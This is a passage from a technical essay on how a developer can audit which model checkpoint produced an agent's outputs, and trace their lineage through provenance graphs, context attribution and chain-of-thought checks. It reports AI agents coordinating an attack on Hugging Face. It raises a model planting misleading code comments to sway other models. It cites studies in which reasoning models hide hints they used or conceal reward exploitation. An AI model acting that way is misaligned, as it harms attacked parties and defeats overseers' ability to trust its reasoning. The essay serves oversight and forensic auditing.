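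*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the prompts, the answers and the claimed model's weights. It calculates how improbable each answer is under that model, compared with the model's typical output. It then adjusts for differences in sampling settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that are still unusual. If there are too many, the provider has probably mixed in another model. An absolute test like this also helps with the fallback problem, because it can show that a text is implausible for every candidate.

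On 26 honest endpoints, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9 percent. That is acceptable for checking one provider, but an investigator who tested 1,000 batches of correctly labeled text could get dozens of false alarms. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of 200 answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It easily recognized models from another company.

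The previous release of the same model, the case most like M-1 and M-2, was much harder to detect. The test compared Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen3.6-27B, using default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens. When a quarter of the answers came from the older release, the method caught 98 percent of substitutions if a third-party provider had supplied them, but only 7 percent if they came from the developer's own platform. An investigator with the weights of both M-1 and M-2 has an easier task, because they can compare the two models directly and a single checkpoint probably wrote all of score.py. Even so, the difference between 98 and 7 percent shows that serving conditions can strongly affect the result.

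Saving the random seed makes the check more precise. Sampling software often adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, and the seed determines the noise. Karvonen and colleagues recompute this total for every possible token:

total = score + temperature × noise

Temperature controls how much the noise matters. If the recomputation produces the logged token, there is no discrepancy. Otherwise, the gap between the two tokens' totals measures how badly the logged token fits. Over 98 percent of tokens matched when the model and settings were correct.

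Karvonen and colleagues' method could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly with 300 tokens, but it typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of the model's working memory. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, it couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the hardware also varied. These tests changed the model's precision or sampling, so they don't directly measure how well the method distinguishes two stages of training. Monitors don't need the sampling seed, so a developer that keeps logs only for monitoring may well not record it. The method can also work from token probabilities alone, but it then needs about five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as compression.

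A developer could instead save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the last internal layer once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes, so the 1,200 tokens of score.py would need about 10 kilobytes. To check the fingerprint, an investigator runs the claimed model on the logged text and compares the values. The test rejects the claimed model if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), or if the finer differences are too large.

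In the experiments, at most 28 exponents differed when the right model was running, even across different hardware and software, and at least 125 differed when the wrong one was. The method made no errors, but the four models tested were very different from one another. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) is significantly harder to detect, so the result is weak evidence that the method could separate M-1 from M-2.

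The fingerprint also depends on the prompt. At least 67 exponents differed when the researchers altered the system prompt, so the correct checkpoint would fail the test if R1's log lacked it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a matching fingerprint shows that a model could have processed the text, but somebody else could have written it. They also haven't tested their method with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Ong and colleagues' method can't detect a provider that writes the text with a small model and uses the large one only to produce the fingerprint.

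Routine checks of this kind are practical. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model partly on computers outside the project's control and used TOPLOC to verify their work. The checks ran up to 100 times faster than the original generation, and checking only a random sample saved more time.

### Why the weights have to survive

All three methods require running the claimed model on the logged text. If the developer has deleted M-1's weights, nobody can calculate the probabilities M-1 would have given to score.py, and there is nothing to check a TOPLOC record against. Cryptographic proofs might avoid this problem in principle, but Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would need about 23 days to produce a proof for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model.

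The Hugging Face investigation shows how a developer can lose access to a model just when its identity becomes important. METR attributed about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to HPIM, its abbreviation for OpenAI's "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5 percent to Sol. It couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models. The final set of transcripts from OpenAI was already divided by model, with 1,074 from HPIM and 122 from Sol. Sol's share of the transcripts is higher because they cover agents that used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack.

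After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM and blocked research access to it. METR couldn't query the model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. METR therefore couldn't have confirmed HPIM's role by running it on the transcripts, and the attribution depended on OpenAI's labels. This is no reason to doubt the labels, since a company usually knows which model it launched in a test, and the transcripts were only weeks old. An investigator with only an alias and a two-year-old log would need an independent check more.

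For identification, encrypting the model is much better than deleting it, because OpenAI could presumably restore it under strict controls. A developer that distrusts a model has good reason to take it out of use, but it can still keep a copy. The identification check doesn't require giving the model any tools or letting it write anything.

Chauvin and colleagues' method could preserve some evidence even after deletion. They send the letter "x" to an endpoint and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then average ten responses from each of two periods and compare the averages to test whether the model has changed. On 290 altered versions of five small models, the method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it could detect changes in some models after a single step of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents at OpenAI's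 GPT-4.1 prices.

A developer could save these probabilities for every checkpoint at release and for every alias each hour. Years later, an investigator could compare the records for "research-latest" on May 12 with those for M-1 and M-2 without having either model. The comparison would help confirm the table of aliases, but a software update could also change the probabilities. It would not prove which checkpoint wrote score.py, since none of the measurements come from R1.

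### What counts as the same model

So far, the example has assumed that the developer knows what it means to stop trusting M. Depending on what went wrong, it could mean distrusting M-2 alone, every model fine-tuned from M-2, or every model that started from the same base (the general model produced by the first and longest stage of training).

| What went wrong | Runs to re-examine | Record needed |
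|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the system prompt | All runs with that prompt | Prompt version for each run |
| The serving software had a bug | All runs on the affected servers while the bug was present | Server and software version for each call |
| M-2's last stage of training was faulty | Runs by M-2 and by models fine-tuned from it | Parent of each checkpoint |
| The base model has a fault | Runs by every model from that base | Parents, back to the base |

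The first two causes don't involve the weights. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 when a modified system prompt reached xAI's model Grok on the social network X. Rogue employees reportedly caused two of them and a bad update caused the third. Withdrawing every result from the affected checkpoint would have been excessive, and checking only that checkpoint could have missed others that received the same prompt. The bug in Anthropic's serving software likewise calls for a search by date and server.

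If the fault lies in the weights, a broad definition may be safer, because fine-tuning may not remove the fault and the developer may not know at which stage it arose. But a company may build most of its models on one base, so a broad definition could mean re-examining most of what its agents have ever produced. A reasonable compromise is to begin with the suspect checkpoint and its fine-tunes, and include other models from the same base only if tests find the fault in them too. Those tests are possible only for models whose weights survive.

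A narrow definition also requires much more accurate identification. To find the work of M-2 alone, an investigator has to distinguish it from M-1's, and the checks are least reliable at telling those two models apart. If both models are under suspicion, R1 belongs on the list whichever of them wrote score.py, and the alias is enough as long as it never pointed to a model outside the family.

The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to classify in this way. Most of the attacking agents ran on HPIM, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which makes it the obvious model to distrust. But about 35 of the 700 agents, or 5 percent, ran on Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI redacted some details of HPIM's training from METR's report, so outsiders can't tell whether the two models share a base. METR also didn't examine whether HPIM had generated training data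 for other models, a connection that a record of parent checkpoints wouldn't show.

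## Recovering which outputs were built from which

An investigator who has identified R1 and M still doesn't know what became of score.py. R1 led to classifier C through an engineer's edit, a run by another model and a training job. Most of these steps leave explicit traces, such as a file name in a command, which an investigator could in principle join into one graph. The memo that repeats R1's conclusion left no such trace, so connecting it to R1 requires other methods.

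### Why a log in time order is not enough

The extract below comes from R2, the invented run in which N removes the less honest examples from a training set.

| Step | What N did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Listed the project folder | score.py, examples.csv, notes.txt and 40 other names |
| 3 | Opened score.py | The script's 120 lines, including the engineer's 30 |
| 4 | Opened notes.txt | A colleague's notes on another project |
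| 5 | Saved filter.py, a program that loads score.py and drops low-scoring examples | File created |
| 6–211 | Repaired an unrelated fault in the test software | Various |
| 212 | Ran filter.py on examples.csv | "Kept 40,000 of 50,000, saved to kept.csv" |

Steps 211 and 212 are adjacent but unrelated. Step 212 depends on the program that N saved more than 200 steps earlier. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) gives both patterns as reasons why a chronological log hides the flow of data. An investigator who assumed that each step builds on the few before it would connect the training data to the repair work and miss M's script.

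### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a vocabulary for describing how things came about. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or a piece of software, so the engineer and M are both agents in this sense.

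Four relations do most of the work in tracing lineage:

- *used*: an activity began to make use of an entity;
- *wasGeneratedBy*: an activity finished producing a new entity;
- *wasDerivedFrom*: somebody or something made one entity by transforming, updating or building on another;
- *wasInformedBy*: one activity used something that another activity generated, without stating what it was.

Two more relations, *wasAssociatedWith* and *wasAttributedTo*, connect activities and entities to the agents responsible for them.

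Because an entity has "fixed aspects", the versions of score.py before and after the engineer's edit are two entities, and the second is a revision of the first. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which can count as two entities, the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge.

In these terms, the chain from R1 to C looks like this. PROV links point backward in time, from a result to its source.

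| Later item | Link | Earlier item | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| score.py, version 1 | wasGeneratedBy | R1 | R1's log, step 3 |
| Engineer's edit | used | score.py, version 1 | Git history |
| score.py, version 2 | wasGeneratedBy | Engineer's edit | Git history |
| R2 | used | score.py, version 2 | R2's log, steps 3 and 5 |
| 40,000 examples | wasGeneratedBy | R2 | R2's log, step 212 |
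| Training of C | used | 40,000 examples | Settings of the training job |
| Classifier C | wasGeneratedBy | Training of C | Settings of the training job |

The monitoring logs contain only three of the seven links. The engineer's edit is in Git, and the training job may have run on a system that no agent touched. If nobody knew which file had passed from the edit to R2, an investigator could still record that R2 *wasInformedBy* the edit, but that link wouldn't show whether the file included M's lines.

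None of the seven rows uses *wasDerivedFrom*, because that relation requires a judgment. According to W3C, one entity can derive from another only if a chain of use and generation connects them, but such a chain isn't enough to establish derivation. If a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, most people wouldn't say the painting derives from that paint. Similarly, in R2, N opened notes.txt and later produced the 40,000 examples, but the examples don't derive from the notes. W3C deliberately leaves open how to decide such cases.

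*Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) defines part of an output as dependent on part of the input if changing that part of the input may change that part of the output. Different scores would have led filter.py to keep different examples, so the 40,000 examples it kept depend on score.py. The article applies this definition to database queries, which follow rules that a program can analyze. An investigator can analyze filter.py in the same way, but not how a language model used a page of notes.

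### Reconstructing the links after a run

AgentTrails is a prototype that builds a provenance graph from an ordinary log, with no preparation before the run. It turns each tool call into an activity and each input, output or returned value into an entity. Linking a call to its own outputs is easy because the log stores them together, but finding which later calls used those outputs is difficult.

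The program first looks for exact evidence. It collects the identifying strings for each output from the tool's response, such as a file name, a path, a web address or a storage number. Then it searches the arguments of each later call for the same strings. The rule for adding a link from an output *e* to a call *a* is:

keys(*e*) ∩ references(*a*) ≠ ∅, where *e* came before *a*

The output and the later call must share at least one identifying string. Requiring the call to come later prevents circular links, in which two steps each depend on the other.

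If the script M wrote in R1 contains the name of a file from its earlier folder listing, the rule adds a link between the two. The shared name is more specific evidence than the order of the entries.

In R2, the rule correctly connects step 5 to step 212 because the name filter.py appears in both. It may miss the connection from score.py to filter.py. In Python, for example, a program can load score.py with the line "import score", which omits ".py". A search for the exact file name would then find no match in the text N saved at step 5, and the link between M's script and the training data would be missing.

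In such cases, AgentTrails also looks for values, search terms, table columns and other tokens that appear in an earlier response and again in a later call. Examples are the word "score" and the names of the functions in M's script. Because words can recur by chance, the program stores these matches as candidate links rather than established ones.

A language model then receives the draft graph and the candidates, and proposes changes. The program accepts a change only if it refers to items that exist in the graph, follows chronological order, and connects an activity to an entity. These checks prevent the model from inventing a file or making a step depend on a later one, though it can still choose a plausible but wrong link between two real items. The finished graph keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinguishable, so an investigator can accept the exact links fairly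 quickly and check the others against the log.

Wu and colleagues tried the prototype on an agent's solution to a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph showed that several separate quantities were used to compute one constant. Two calculations of energy shifts used that constant, and their results gave the final frequency. Related calls could be far apart in the raw log. They also applied the prototype to runs that analyzed cancer datasets, where the highest-scoring run had a short, direct path from the data to the result.

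These are demonstrations, and the accuracy of the links is still unknown. The researchers have marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 logs and call the first results promising, but they haven't published how many links the program finds or how many of its links are wrong. Ten logs is also a small test, since errors probably cluster within logs. Other groups can't easily measure the accuracy themselves, because Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalog that tests the complete provenance chain.

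An investigator who has to follow several links in a row needs a method that is highly accurate on each one. If a method recovered each of the seven links from R1 to C with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, it would recover the whole chain only 48 percent of the time.

### Recording the links during a run

The alternative is instrumentation. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the W3C model with classes for AI agents, and provide software that fills in the graph while the agent works. The main additions are:

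- an *AIAgent*, which is a type of agent in W3C's sense;
- an *AgentTool*, which is one execution of a tool by that agent;
- an *AIModelInvocation*, which is one call to a model;
- a *Prompt*, an *AIModel* and a *ResponseData* object, which hold what went into the call, which model answered and what it returned.

Each model call *used* a prompt and a model, and generated a response that the graph attributes to the agent. Each tool execution *wasInformedBy* the model calls it relied on, and it *used* its own inputs and generated its own outputs.

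The same graph contains tasks that involve no AI, grouped into workflows and campaigns, along with the data they used and generated. This helps trace lineage. If the developer had instrumented C's training job as well as R2, both would be in one graph and the investigator wouldn't have to look up the job's settings separately.

To instrument a tool, a programmer adds one line, called a decorator, above the function that implements it. The software then records the function's inputs and outputs each time it runs. The programmer also wraps the model in code that records the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. The name could be an alias, so a developer that wanted to know whether M-1 or M-2 had answered would have to record the checkpoint too.

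The software extends Flowcept, an open-source system that the same group describes in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025). A sample record comes from a chemistry program that calculates the energy needed to break a molecular bond. Its "used" field lists the molecule's fragments and other inputs, and its "generated" field lists the resulting energies. The record also includes the time, the computer and identifiers for the task, workflow and campaign. Flowcept holds records in memory and sends them in batches so that recording interferes less with the main work. It can also monitor file systems and databases through adapters, which don't require changes to the program.

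Souza and colleagues demonstrated PROV-AGENT on a planned system for 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds a metal part, sensors collect data on each layer. A physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer, and another program scores them. An AI agent running on GPT-4o then picks one. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so one error can carry over into later layers.

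The researchers showed how to answer five questions from the graph. Starting from a decision, a user can trace it back to the original sensor data, see the options and reasoning behind it, retrieve the exact prompt and response, or see how it influenced later activities. A user can also start from an error and trace its origin and spread. Tracing the spread of an error is close to what the developer needs after losing trust in M.

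The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers used a workflow that imitates the real one. They did not report how many links the software missed or how much it slowed the work. The printing loop is also an easy case because its designers decided in advance which data each step would receive, whereas a research agent such as N chooses its own files as it goes.

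### How the two methods compare

| | AgentTrails: reconstruction | PROV-AGENT: instrumentation |
|---|---|---|
| Links it can miss | Uses of a file that no call names; reworded content | Anything done by tools that nobody instrumented; files that a tool opens without receiving them as inputs |
| False links it can add | Two files with the same name; words that recur by chance | Inputs that a tool received but ignored |
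| Main costs | Processing each log, including calls to a language model | Programming work before the run; extra records for every run |
| Works on existing logs | Yes | No |

Given the last row, the developer in the example can only reconstruct, because it became interested in M's work years after R1. Reconstruction also saves work, since the developer builds graphs only for the logs it investigates. The saving is smaller when tracing forward, because any run after R1 might have used score.py and the developer has to find the likely ones before it can build their graphs.

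For future runs, instrumentation looks better, because it can record links that a later reader would have to guess. But those records are only as good as the designers' definition of a link. Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, instrumented a small coding agent with W3C's vocabulary. Their software records that each action *wasInformedBy* the one immediately before it. They use these links to distinguish actions that ran in sequence from actions that ran at the same time. That is a reasonable purpose, but W3C defines the relation to mean that something passed from one activity to the other. Applied to R2, the software would link the unrelated repair at step 211 to the filtering at step 212.

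Aryan and Ekaputra find what an action affected by looking for other actions that used the same file. The median query took only about 13 milliseconds, though on a graph from a single small repair task. The published query doesn't distinguish writing a file from reading it or check which action came first, so two tests that only read the same settings file would appear to affect each other. The researchers haven't yet measured how accurately the graph represents what happened.

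Both reconstruction from a log and decorators on tools can miss what happens inside a program. At step 212, the tool received a command that named filter.py and examples.csv. When filter.py then loaded score.py, score.py appeared in neither the command nor the printed result. A recorder at the operating-system level could capture that load, because the operating system handled the request. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) describes systems that record such events from the moment a computer starts until it shuts down. They can record every file that filter.py opens, whatever language N wrote it in, but they also record a great many other events, most of them irrelevant to the investigation.

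### Links that cross from one run to another

R1 and R2 have separate logs, and most of these methods build a graph of one run at a time. AgentTrails can combine several graphs to compare them. It merges steps that play similar roles in different runs, which shows how two agents approached the same kind of task but wouldn't show that one had used the other's file.

Shared files are the simplest connection between runs. If the records of both runs contain a hash of score.py, a database can join the run that wrote a given version to every run that read it. A path alone doesn't identify the version. If five runs wrote to the same path over two years, a graph with a single node for that path would connect R2 to all five, including those that changed the file after R2 had finished.

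Systems that record a whole computer deal with this by creating a new version of a file or running program in the graph whenever data flows into it. Otherwise, a program that reads a file and then writes to it would depend on the file while the file depended on the program, creating a cycle in the graph. With versions, R2 depends only on the version of score.py that N loaded, and through that version on the engineer's edit and R1.

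Package stores make the connection harder to find. If the engineer had put score.py into an internal package called honesty-tools, which other runs install with one command, N would have had no reason to open the script. R2's log might then contain none of M's text, and a search for distinctive lines would fail. The log would contain the install command, but "install honesty-tools" doesn't specify a version, just as "research-latest" doesn't specify a checkpoint. The investigator needs the exact version that R2 received and the store's record of which files went into it. A package can also install others automatically, so R2 might have run M's code from a package that N never asked for.

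A shared store can also create false links if the record is too coarse. In the Hugging Face case, a graph that included only which agents had connected to the shared server would link each of them to all the others. *HADES* (2024), a paper on attacks against company networks, describes the same problem when investigators link computers merely because one connected to the other. A useful record shows which agent posted a given file and which agents downloaded it.

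Many agents can save notes for later sessions, but these are harder to trace because the text often changes along the way. Suppose M had saved the note "longer questions reduce honesty" at the end of R1. A program that tidies up the memory might later merge this note with two others into a general rule about question length, which N then reads in R2. The new text would have a different hash and might share no distinctive words with the original.

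Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent has to record the origin of a memory when it saves it. They propose storing each note with its source, time, author, supporting evidence and any later changes. When an agent retrieves notes, the system should record the query, the notes returned, and the claims or actions that followed. If a note later turns out to be wrong, the developer could find the affected work instead of discarding everything the agent had done since.

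If the memory system didn't do this, an investigator can examine only the text of the note. All the memory systems that Wang and colleagues compared at least partially supported recording writes and retrievals, but none fully supported handling conflicting notes or checking a note against its evidence.

### When everything descends from everything

For language models, recording too many links is at least as serious an error as missing some. At each step, a model receives its context, which normally includes the earlier messages, files and tool results from the same run, so in a literal sense it uses all of them every time it writes. If every step in a 212-step run were linked to every earlier step, the graph would have 22,366 links.

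The choice of rule therefore determines how large the lineage of the 40,000 examples becomes.

| What counts as used | Sources of the 40,000 examples in R2 |
|---|---|
| Everything in N's context | The results of all earlier steps, including notes.txt and the whole repair |
| Every file N opened | score.py, notes.txt and all the files N opened during the repair |
| Every file that the filtering program ran or loaded | filter.py, score.py and examples.csv |

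The narrowest rule, which counts only what the program loaded, gives the best answer here, but it can miss real influences. If notes.txt had contained advice about which scores to treat as low, that advice would have affected the threshold N wrote into filter.py, but the rule would still have left out notes.txt.

The difference between a broad and a narrow rule for counting ancestors grows quickly over generations of runs. Suppose each run has the outputs of 10 earlier runs in its context but builds on only 2 of them. If they are all different, a run has 100,000 ancestors five generations back under the broad rule and 32 under the narrow one. Descendants multiply in the same way. If the developer stops trusting M and looks for everything that descends from M's work, a broad rule could return most of what the company has produced since. That list would be nearly useless, because the company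 can't re-examine all of it and can't tell which items matter.

More detailed logging doesn't solve the problem, because even a log of every token shows only what the model received and wrote, not which inputs made a difference. For a developer that wants an auditable agent, Wang and colleagues recommend logging individual steps and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on rules for human reviewers.

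They also recommend marking where each link came from. Software can record a link directly, a person or model can infer it later, or the agent can declare it. If N had written "filtered with the honesty script from the evaluation project" in its closing message, that would be a declared link. Declared links are helpful leads, but Wang and colleagues consider them the weakest type because an agent can cite something it didn't use or omit something it did.

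### Remedies from computer security

Security researchers faced this problem long before language models, and call it dependency (or dependence) explosion. After an attack, an investigator follows links between programs, files and network connections to find how the attacker got in. A program such as a web browser may run for days, receive data from hundreds of sites and save many files. If the record shows only what went in and what came out, any file could have come from any site. According to *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a program with *m* inputs and *n* outputs has up to *m* × *n* possible flows, which more detailed recording could ideally reduce to about *m* + *n*. With 200 inputs and 50 outputs, there would be about 250 flows instead of up to 10,000.

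*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a realistic case. A user keeps an email program and a browser open for 29 minutes, views 14 emails and visits 11 websites. One email links to a malicious page, from which the user downloads and runs a program that opens a back door. The investigator starts from the malicious program and has to find the email. The standard record lists 225 network connections for the browser, any of which could be the source.

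Lee and colleagues compared four ways of building the graph.

| Method | Links in the graph | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Linux log | 354 | Includes the right email among all the others |
| Also record which part of a file each program used | 354 | No improvement, because the programs read whole files |
| Divide the run at each network read | 145 | Loses the connection to the right email |
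| BEEP, the researchers' method | 23 | Leads to the right email |

The third result shows the risk of using simple methods to shrink a graph. One such method removed more than half of the links, including the one the investigator needed. Choosing the connection closest in time to when the file was saved wouldn't have worked either, because the browser saved the file after a delay. During that delay, 21 harmless connections were active, and the closest one was to Google.

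BEEP divides a long-running program into units. Lee and colleagues examined 94 such programs and found that all were built around loops. Each pass through a loop typically handles one request, such as opening an email or loading a page. BEEP finds these loops and adds code to record where each pass begins and ends, and when one pass hands work to another. An output then depends only on the inputs to its own unit and any connected units. In three case studies, the graphs of these dependencies were on average 41 times smaller than the standard ones. The programs ran less than 1.4 percent slower, and the logs took up about 12 percent more space.

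Later systems find the units in different ways, and the choice resembles the one between PROV-AGENT and AgentTrails. *MPI* (2017) relies on programmers to mark the high-level tasks in their code, because BEEP learns from trial runs that may not cover everything. In its tests, MPI produced cleaner graphs than BEEP with less overhead. *ProPatrol* (2018) leaves the programs unchanged and uses existing records of system calls (requests to the operating system) to infer when a program started and finished handling one user activity, such as reading a particular email.

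The idea of units applies only partly to agents. A browser can load one page mostly independently of the last, but a model's context carries over from step to step. Sub-agents are probably the closest equivalent. If N had given the repair in steps 6 to 211 to a sub-agent with an empty context, the sub-agent's work could have depended on score.py only if N passed the script on or the sub-agent opened it. N would have received only a short report on the repair. The log would then divide into two parts with few connections between them, and an investigator could check those connections by hand. When an agent's software replaces a long context with a summary, the effect is similar, because later steps can draw on earlier ones only through the summary or saved files.

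Other remedies reduce the graph after it is built. *After the Breach* (2024) describes NoDoze, which scores events by how unusual they are, and ProvDetector, which selects a sample of representative paths. Both are suited to finding an attack, since an attacker's actions tend to differ from normal work, but they are much less suitable for tracing M's influence. Running a colleague's script on a dataset is routine in research, so a filter for unusual events would probably discard the link between score.py and R2. A sample of paths could also leave out C, which the developer would want on its list.

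These graphs can be far larger than people can handle. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) mentions graphs with more than a million links and cites a survey in which managers of security products said 10 to 100 would be ideal. A developer tracing a model's work may accept a longer list, especially if software does the first review, but still needs to decide what to examine first.

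Ranking the links by strength is safer than deleting the weak ones. Programs that ran or loaded score.py would come first, along with anything made from their results, which puts R2, the 40,000 examples and C near the top. Runs in which an agent opened the script and then wrote something similar would come next, followed by runs that only had it in their context. The order should depend on the suspected fault, though. If score.py scores long answers wrongly, every program that ran it is affected. But if M may have left misleading comments in the code to influence other models, a run in which N only read the file could matter more.

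## Influence that no log entry states

File names and hashes can connect score.py to classifier C, but influence also passes without identifiers. The staff memo repeats R1's conclusion about long questions without a citation. A researcher might take an idea from a conversation with an agent and use it a month later. A developer might train a new model on M's outputs and pass on a habit of M's that nobody can see in the data. The available evidence depends largely on whether the borrower was a model or a person, because a developer that kept a model's weights can rerun it with something changed.

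### Measuring influence by removing an input

Suppose notes.txt did contain advice for N in R2 on which scores to treat as low, and filter.py drops every example that scores below 0.7. The log doesn't show whether the advice affected the choice of that cutoff.

Context attribution is a way to test this. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define it as finding the parts of a context that led a model to write a given statement. They distinguish this from finding parts that merely support the statement, since a page can agree with a sentence without having contributed to it. The simplest method, called leave-one-out, removes one input and measures how far the log probability of the output falls:

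influence = log p(output with the input) − log p(output without the input)

Suppose N gives the threshold line a probability of 0.6 when notes.txt is in its context and 0.15 when it isn't. The influence is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51 − (−1.90), or about 1.39, so the notes made the line four times as likely. A score of zero would mean that the notes had no effect on the line's probability. Like identifying a checkpoint, this calculation requires the model's weights and the complete context.

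The method breaks down when the same information appears twice. Suppose a comment in score.py gives the same advice as the notes.

| Advice in N's context | Probability of the threshold line |
|---|---|
| In both files | 0.6 |
| Only in notes.txt | 0.6 |
| Only in score.py | 0.6 |
| In neither | 0.15 |

Removing either copy alone leaves the probability at 0.6, so each file scores zero, but removing both gives a score of 1.39. An investigator could remove inputs in pairs, but the 211 steps before step 212 form 22,155 pairs, and the test would still fail if there were a third copy of the advice.

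Agents also make copies themselves. If N had written "the notes suggest 0.7" in its chain of thought, that remark would stay in the context after the investigator removed the notes, and the threshold line would still be likely.

ContextCite handles duplicates somewhat better. It repeatedly removes a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, and records the probability of the output. It then fits a linear model to the log odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) instead of the log probability, which gives each source a weight. In the example, the log odds are 0.41 if at least one copy is present and −1.73 if neither is. They therefore average 0.41 with notes.txt and −0.66 without it, since the comment is also missing half the time. The difference gives notes.txt a weight of about 1.07. The comment gets the same weight, so the two copies share the total effect of 2.14.

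But each further copy halves the weights again. With six copies, each would get about 0.07. ContextCite also pushes small weights toward zero, on the assumption that only a few sources usually matter. A conclusion that many files repeat is therefore the hardest to trace to any one of them.

### How well the methods work, and what they cost

Leave-one-out needs one extra calculation for every source. ContextCite can need fewer. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 random removals for a context of 98 sentences. With leave-one-out, scoring every token in a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 calculations. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate all these scores with a number of calculations that depends on the permitted error and not on the length of the prompt. Their proof assumes that the model's output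 satisfies a stability condition, and they tried the method only on a small retrieval task. Duplicates would still get a score of zero, because the method estimates the same leave-one-out scores.

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 agent logs and marked the main cause of one action in each. These marks are judgments made with help from language models and reviewed by people, not measurements of cause. Leave-one-out ranked the marked cause first in 53.7 percent of cases. A method that reveals the log piece by piece, and credits each piece with the resulting rise in the action's probability, did so in 36.9 percent.

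Many of the logs came from tests in which someone tried to trick the agent. For ordinary actions that advanced the user's task, which are closer to research work, the order reversed, with leave-one-out finding the cause in 37.2 percent of cases and the piece-by-piece method in 62.1 percent. When at least one other step separated the cause from an ordinary action, leave-one-out found the cause only 12 percent of the time. One likely reason is that an agent restates its instructions as it works, which creates duplicates. The logs averaged between 7 and 22 components, depending on the type, so R2 would probably be harder still.

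A model's weights can also hold a hidden copy of a fact that appears in its sources. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave models a question with several retrieved passages, then changed a fact, such as a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages. A model that switched to the altered fact had used the passages, while one that kept its original answer had relied on memory. Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the testable claims came from memory.

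The researchers then checked whether attribution methods could tell the two groups apart without changing the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model they tried it with. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without all the passages did better, averaging 0.79. But this comparison mostly measures whether the model could already produce the fact without them, and a model that could may still have drawn on the passages.

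The two kinds of hidden copy are also easy to confuse. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) includes a rule that credits the weights when no input has a positive leave-one-out score. This rule would wrongly credit N's training for the threshold line, because N had read two copies of the advice.

A large score is useful evidence that an input mattered, but a score near zero shows little. Changing the input, as Abbas and colleagues did, is a better test than removing it. For example, an investigator could change the value recommended in the notes from 0.7 to 0.5 and see whether N writes 0.5, but would have to change every copy of the value. Abbas and colleagues at first overlooked the titles of the passages, and this oversight roughly doubled the share of claims that seemed to come from memory.

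### The chain of thought as evidence

Reading N's chain of thought to check whether the notes appear in it would take much less effort. This works only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it includes what influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. They used six types of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed chain of thought is not necessarily faithful. Models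 trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second method of judging the same answers gave an overall average of 82.6 percent. No single faithfulness rate therefore applies to all logs, so an investigator would need to measure the rate for the model and type of influence in question.

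One of the hints resembles an agent building on earlier work. It told the model that it had already answered the same question in a previous conversation and had picked a certain option. Models acknowledged this hint only 35.5 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the five types that Young compared. They acknowledged an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access 79.4 percent of the time. These rates are better for monitoring than for tracing lineage, where the typical influence is an innocent earlier result.

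*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no planted hints. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.
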